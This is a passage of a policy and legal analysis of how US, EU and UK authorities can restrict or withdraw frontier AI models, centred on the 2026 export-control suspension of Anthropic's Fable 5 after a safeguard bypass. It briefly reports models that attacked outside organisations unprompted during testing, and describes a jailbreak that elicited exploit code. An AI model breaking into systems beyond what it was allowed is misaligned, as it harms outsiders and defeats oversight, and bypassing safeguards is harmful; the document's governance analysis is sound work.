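In Illinois, officials must review each incident report from a developer, and they can pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. A cyber agency could then warn the owners of vulnerable systems, and an office that received similar reports from three companies might spot a problem that each company had thought was isolated. Members of the public can report incidents too, so an outside tester who saw a real incident wouldn't have to wait for the developer to report it.

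The reports may give regulators little information. The Illinois law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what occurred. It doesn't require logs, the cause or a plan to prevent a repeat. The European code requires considerably more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and what the developer has done in response. Those details would make the European report much more useful to an official trying to decide whether a model is still dangerous.

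The public learns less, because California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and release only anonymised, combined information once a year. A hospital choosing an AI model therefore won't be able to find out which developer had an incident. Illinois's first annual report is due by January 2029, and by then the model involved may have been off the market for a year or two.

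None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for an answer after filing a report, and none lets the recipient order a fix or hold back a model. The developer in the example could send California a full account of the official's finding on day nine and launch on day ten without breaking any reporting rule. These duties may not last in their present form. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

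From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact people, and has nothing to do with whether the model is safe. A developer that doesn't file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

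## Restricting or withdrawing a model under existing US law

None of the state reporting laws lets an official hold back a model. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline within a day. These rules let the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology goes to foreigners. The government had never before forced a leading AI model off the market, and Congress had not written the rules for that purpose.

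### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic had told officials about the planned launch several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

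Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower bypass and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government learned of it almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's leading models.

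The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had recently given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

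Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

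Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

### What Amazon had found

The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

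If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers very little they couldn't already get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit against the government.

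The administration described something much worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials were concerned the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. They also complained that Anthropic had dismissed their concern when they raised it. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had never refused to fix anything.

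Anthropic's technical argument is stronger on the public evidence, though it ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. If any bypass justified withdrawal, every leading model would have to be withdrawn, so officials needed to show that this one helped attackers do something other available models couldn't. They don't appear to have published any evidence of this.

It is also unclear whether government testing played any part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

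But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It would be odd for CAISI to conclude this if its own findings had justified the withdrawal. Transformer's reporting that CAISI had little influence seems more plausible, so the best-known withdrawal of an AI model probably wasn't a response to a failed government test.

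### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

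Fable 5 stayed offline. The model that came back first had weaker safeguards, but its users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the fix made the model slightly less useful, although in Anthropic's view the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

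The return had conditions. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or if "circumstances change".

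The dispute also led Anthropic to begin drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would consider how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored very low on the first measure. A shared scale might not have settled the argument in June, but officials would have had to explain which score they disputed.

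### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

OpenAI went through a milder version of this a few days before Fable 5 returned. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick that day.

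OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the series, on 26 June to about 20 customers. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

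For a model with strong hacking skills, this was a better remedy than the one Anthropic got. Some customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol from the first day, and everyone else waited 13 days. The letter to Anthropic cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

The process was no more transparent, though. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, complained that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that, by mid-July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists for their cybersecurity programmes. The White House still called participation voluntary.

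### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a hostile country's military-intelligence services.

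BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. It has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. The military-intelligence rule concerns certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick restricted access for every foreign national, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

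The weakest part of the government's case is probably the claim that using a model counts as exporting it. A user who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

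Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs even though people can work backwards from them to the source code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The weights clearly fit the rules, although controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. A dangerous answer might also count as controlled technology if it contained the information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But that would justify blocking all foreign access only if the model's filters didn't work, so a government test of the safeguards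 would be central evidence.

The official with ten days left could pass the finding to BIS, which is in the same department as CAISI, and BIS could send a letter before the launch. But this tool would be a poor fit for many unsafe models. A developer that could check nationality could go on selling the model to Americans, including American criminals. A model that attacks outsiders without being asked, as Mythos 5 did in testing, is just as dangerous when all its users are American. Export rules also generally exempt published software, so they would probably do little about a model whose weights anyone can already download.

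### The other legal tools

Officials have other powers, most of which fit the problem even less well.

| Power | What officials can do | Trigger | Fit to an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence for foreign access | Risk of military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Fast, but aimed at foreigners |
| Defense Production Act | Prioritise defence contracts, support production, collect information | A national defence or industrial need | Might produce information, but unlikely to stop a launch |
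| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A national emergency over a threat from abroad | Better for a foreign model than an American one |
| Government purchasing | Refuse to buy the model, or set conditions | A procurement decision | Leaves the model on sale to most other customers |
| Consumer protection | Ask for an order against unfair or deceptive conduct | Deception, or likely substantial injury to consumers | Good if the developer exaggerates its safeguards |
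| State court orders | Ask a judge to stop unlawful or harmful conduct | A breach of state law, or a public nuisance | Possible, but hard to prove before any harm occurs |

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 is mainly meant to get companies to produce what the country needs in an emergency. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to require AI testing, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier think the Act's power to gather information is much better suited to inspecting a company's books and records for weak points in supply chains than to compelling access to a model. A developer would have a strong argument that a law for increasing production doesn't let the president stop a product.

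**Emergency economic powers** under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are available only if the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from outside the United States, so they would be hard to use against an American company's model. The Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that protection when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would surely argue that the protection covers a model's answers too. The powers might work better against an American cloud company that hosted a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, but copies of the weights would still exist elsewhere.

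**Government purchasing** gives officials the most freedom, because they can decline to buy a model. They could also make passing a retest a condition of a federal contract, which a developer that wants government business might accept. But officials can easily use a purchasing ban to punish a developer for something other than safety.

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. Rozenshtein considers the label legally dubious, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

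**Consumer protection** falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can ask a federal court to halt unfair or deceptive practices. If testers showed a developer that its safeguards failed and it then advertised them as secure, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. An unfairness claim would be harder to win, but possible. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held a company responsible for software that let fraudsters create cheques on other people's accounts, because the company had not taken reasonable steps to verify its users.

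That case followed years of fraud, whereas an unreleased model hasn't hurt anyone. The FTC has also become less willing to act on the possibility of misuse. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. An official who wanted the FTC to stop a launch would probably need evidence that the developer had misled customers.

**State court orders** don't depend on any federal agency. A state attorney general can ask a judge for a temporary order, sometimes within days, on the grounds that a launch would break state consumer law or create a public nuisance. In California, the strongest case might be against a developer that had launched a model in breach of its own published safety framework. The attorney general would still need the test result, which a federal agency might refuse to share. The developer could argue that a single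 state can't control a national product, and the federal government might well side with the developer.

### Ball and Frazier's argument a month later

In May 2026 Ball and Frazier argued that the president probably couldn't make developers submit their models for vetting. Besides the Defense Production Act, they considered IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, but thought courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched readings either would require. Instead, they proposed two or three weeks of voluntary testing before each major release.

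The June letter doesn't refute their reading of those laws, since Lutnick relied mainly on export controls, which they hadn't discussed. He also didn't order Anthropic to submit to vetting, but he made the consequences of refusing so serious that Anthropic promised early access anyway. Afterwards, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the executive order he was supposed to be working under had ruled out mandatory licensing.

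Ball and Frazier may have been wrong to expect legal limits to matter quickly. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export control law and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains, so no court decided whether the directive was lawful. Officials could issue another at any time, with the same legal doubts.

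Voluntary testing didn't protect Anthropic. The company gave the government weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, much as Ball and Frazier recommended, and still lost the model three days after releasing it. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should keep officials happy, but it would have less reason to think that passing their tests protects a launch from intervention.

### Free speech and fair procedure

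The First Amendment may limit all of these powers. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a close precedent, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls, and an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

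Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is less certain. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The government could also argue that it is controlling a hacking tool because of what the tool does, not the ideas it expresses. That seems a good argument for blocking working attack code, but a much weaker one for shutting down a general-purpose model that millions of people use to write and learn.

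National security can outweigh free speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. But Congress had passed that law specifically for TikTok and other apps under foreign adversaries' control. A judge might defer less to a letter that gave no reasons and relied on rules for military intelligence.

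The procedural objections are also strong. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export control law. They also asked what evidence it had, whether it had applied the same standard to other models, and what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Kessler later confirmed that Commerce's letter had gone through no interagency review. He said none was required, although State, Defense and Energy officials normally review export licence applications.

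A developer would usually challenge an unexplained decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency action. But Congress exempted decisions under the export control law from that Act's review provisions. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is generally harder. Export controls may have appealed to the administration partly for this reason.

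### Requests that are hard to refuse

A legal order names a company, states what it must do and carries a penalty. The company can check the order's legal basis and sue. The request to OpenAI had none of these features, so OpenAI had nothing obvious to challenge. But the request came less than two weeks after officials had forced a rival's models offline, and Altman discussed the launch with the Commerce Secretary who had signed the letter.

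OpenAI could have refused without breaking any known order, but that doesn't mean it agreed freely. An executive with a finished model has to compare two weeks of limited sales with the chance of an indefinite shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that limiting the launch costs $100 million and a shutdown would cost $1 billion. Complying is then cheaper if refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown, even if the company is confident it would eventually win in court. This is why a legally doubtful power can still be effective.

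Kessler made the connection fairly explicit in July. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal to limit the spread of their models. A person familiar with the Anthropic dispute had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

Courts sometimes treat a request as coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. Courts consider factors including the official's tone and regulatory power, any mention of consequences, and whether the company understood the message as a threat. Commerce's power over OpenAI would support a claim of coercion, but there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company, and OpenAI would also have to show that releasing a model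 is protected speech. OpenAI seems very unlikely to bring such a case over a 13-day delay.

A request in December seems to have met more resistance. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found in cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

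The two companies may find it easier to resist together, and no product launch was at stake because the agency was asking about research. They may still be negotiating, so it is too early to say they have refused. But their response suggests that companies don't treat every request from a security agency as an order.

### Reasons, appeals and equal treatment

The June episode shows that the government can get a model withdrawn very quickly if the developer runs it on its own servers. Less than five hours passed between Lutnick's letter and the shutdown. If Fable 5 had been helping criminals break into hospitals, that speed would have been extremely valuable, because a three-month process would have been far too slow.

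But the government would have lost little by giving reasons. It could have kept the details of the bypass secret while disclosing who had tested it, how serious they thought it was and what fix would be enough. Anthropic might have started work on the right fix on the first day. Customers could have judged whether to wait or switch to another model, and outside experts could have told officials about any mistakes in their reading of the evidence.

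An appeal would also have to be fast. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, which is a short time for a federal lawsuit but a long time for a company whose product depended on the model. A judge or an independent panel could review the evidence in private within a few days, while the model stayed offline. That would keep most of the benefit of acting quickly and limit the harm if the withdrawal was a mistake.

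Whether the administration treated developers equally is harder to assess. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. Anthropic replied, in effect, that other models could do everything in Amazon's report. Both may be right, since the official was talking about the model's full abilities and Anthropic was talking about what the bypass had exposed. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later are some evidence that the administration wasn't concerned only with Anthropic.

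Still, the suspicion of a grudge is understandable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to drop the company. Amazon and at least five other companies had called officials in the hours before the letter. The companies may all have had honest concerns, but when a government acts on private calls without publishing the evidence, companies can easily make trouble for a competitor.

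## Ordering a withdrawal under the EU AI Act, and the British contrast

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a way to take an unsafe AI model off the market, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on export controls as the US government did in June. The Act provides a series of steps, from requesting documents to ordering a recall, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only the first step, and it is unclear whether it can use the strongest ones before a model is launched.

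### When the powers began

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gets the extra time, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5 do not.

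The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The consolidated text shows no changes to the four articles that matter most here.

### From a request for documents to a recall

If the developer sells its models in Europe and the AI Office learns of the official's test result, perhaps from UK AISI, the AI Office would probably start by asking the developer for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand the documents that developers are required to keep, along with anything else it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. For instance, it could ask for the developer's own cyber tests. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

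If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 92* of the same text also lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

Officials can get much deeper access than most voluntary testers do. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) let them demand the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so the developer can't learn the test questions.

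Finding the experts may be harder. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators work for developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

Before any of these steps, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. In the example, the developer might offer to sell the model only to vetted security teams until its safeguards pass a retest. If a developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This would be the best outcome for the official, because the developer would agree to a remedy and couldn't quietly drop it later. Christoph warns, however, that developers will notice if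 the first dialogues produce only vague assurances.

If talks fail, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article allows the Commission to order a withdrawal without testing the model, although a court would probably want to know why a milder measure wasn't enough.

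The article uses the word "request" for all these measures, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. It can't itself switch the model off. A withdrawal covers only the EU market, so a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

| Step | Main condition | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Needed to assess compliance | Yes, to more than 30 companies |
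| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Make a developer's commitments binding (Article 93) | Developer offers them in a structured dialogue | None |
| Require risk reduction (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious concern | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing | None |

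### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

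In September the Commission began to talk about stronger measures. Asked by a journalist about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. There is no sign that the Commission had to use Article 92 to get that access.

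A month later the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had broken into outside organisations during testing, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). According to the summary of that report in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and followed up with formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that requests had gone out on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the companies.

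Four months is too soon to expect a fine. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. The AI Office also sees informal compliance talks as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Staffing and politics may also slow a withdrawal. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for another 38 staff. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Officials considering the withdrawal of an American model will surely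 remember that threat.

### Before the launch or only afterwards?

The official has ten days, so it matters whether the Commission can act before a model enters the EU market. Most of the Act's duties apply to a company that places a model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. A developer could argue that the Commission has nothing to regulate until launch day.

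OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to rely on the same exclusion in the October investigation. According to Constantin, lawyers say it means the Act does not cover testing. The argument is much weaker if the company had already released the model when it was tested, because the exclusion ends when the model goes on the market.

The Commission does at least get some warning, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and it can start talks then. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. That may be right, but Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models.

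The strongest support for acting early is in the July procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It must also find prima facie (at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act.

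The second condition is the difficult one. The breach would be a failure to assess the risk properly or to reduce it, not the dangerous capability itself. The official's test result would be good evidence of such a failure if the developer had no answer to it. But the developer could reply that it can't have broken a duty that doesn't begin until launch.

It could also challenge the rule itself. The Act lets the Commission adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and a power to block a launch is arguably much more than a detail. The Commission could cite a decent precedent, *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that it could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation it was enforcing didn't mention them. No court appears to have ruled yet on the equivalent power under the AI Act.

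So the Commission can probably act on launch day, and perhaps earlier with some legal risk. Waiting until launch matters little if the model runs on the developer's own servers, since an order that morning would prevent most of the harm, but the same order could be useless if the developer is publishing the weights.

### What signing the code changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the Commission a better way to exert influence before a model is launched. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and to explain that judgment in the model report they send to the AI Office. A signatory that received the official's result would have to address it in that report or leave out something important, which would be risky if the AI Office had heard about the result from the testers.

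Signing also has advantages for developers. According to Christoph, the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests and will have to supply more detail. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

But signing the code doesn't protect a developer from an evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine, and the underlying duties apply whether or not it signs. Meta hasn't signed, but it must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model that the Act covers, and show in some other way that it has done so. A developer could also leave the code and lose little except the Commission's goodwill, so the code works as an enforcement tool mainly because the Commission can use its powers under the Act.

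### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but the current text of Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for every kind of breach.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. Suppose that launching a month late would lose the developer 10% of that month's revenue, because most customers would keep paying for its older models. A month's revenue is about $4.2 billion, so the delay would cost about $417 million, and the maximum fine is 3.6 times that amount.

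That looks like a strong deterrent, but its strength also depends on how likely the fine is. A company that cared only about money would delay if it saw more than a 28% chance of paying the maximum ($417 million divided by $1.5 billion). The real chance of paying the maximum is probably lower. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine, though it can also increase it.

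The result changes if the developer delays only in Europe. If a fifth of its sales are there, the month's delay costs it about $83 million, and a 6% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make waiting worthwhile. The fine should therefore be fairly effective at keeping a worrying model out of Europe, but much less effective at getting a developer to hold it back everywhere.

Fast growth also weakens the fine. If the new model doubled the company's turnover to $100 billion, the limit on a fine imposed during that year would still be based on the earlier $50 billion.

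### What British law allows

Britain has one of the best government testers of AI models, but no British statute appears to give any authority a power designed to stop a general-purpose model because it is unsafe.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government's King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for new laws, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill, and Parliament does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026.

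Britain isn't unusual in this. A survey of 24 countries by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling the deployment of advanced AI.

A British official with a bad test result could still turn to two existing regulators. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search engines and services where users share content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service. In January 2026 it began investigating X after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The following month, the government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

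The Online Safety Act's powers could be used to take a chatbot offline, but not because its model is skilled at breaking into company networks. The Act mainly covers illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom would also struggle to use it against a model that a developer sells directly to businesses.

Britain's data-protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, can order a company to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot can hardly run without processing personal data, because users type it in. In 2023 Italy's regulator used similar rules to get ChatGPT taken offline there for about a month. That October the British regulator warned Snap that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot, because the company seemed not to have assessed the privacy risks properly.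 Snap produced a better assessment, and the regulator dropped the case.

So a British regulator might get a model switched off within weeks, but only if the developer had breached data-protection law. Once the developer fixed its privacy paperwork, it could bring the model back with its hacking capabilities unchanged.

Other laws apply only in narrow cases. The medicines regulator can remove unsafe software that counts as a medical device. Ministers could conceivably make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if a model threatened serious damage to human welfare, but Parliament would have to approve them within seven days, and they would lapse after 30 days. No government used that power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so using it in response to a test on a simulated network would be a bold step.

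In practice, the official would have to persuade the developer, warn the National Cyber Security Centre and perhaps call a minister. The strongest legal remedy might be in Brussels, if the developer sells in the EU and its agreement with UK AISI allows the institute to share the result.

### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

With that last option, if UK AISI's results led to a model being withdrawn from the EU market, developers might treat the institute as an arm of the AI Office and become less open with it.

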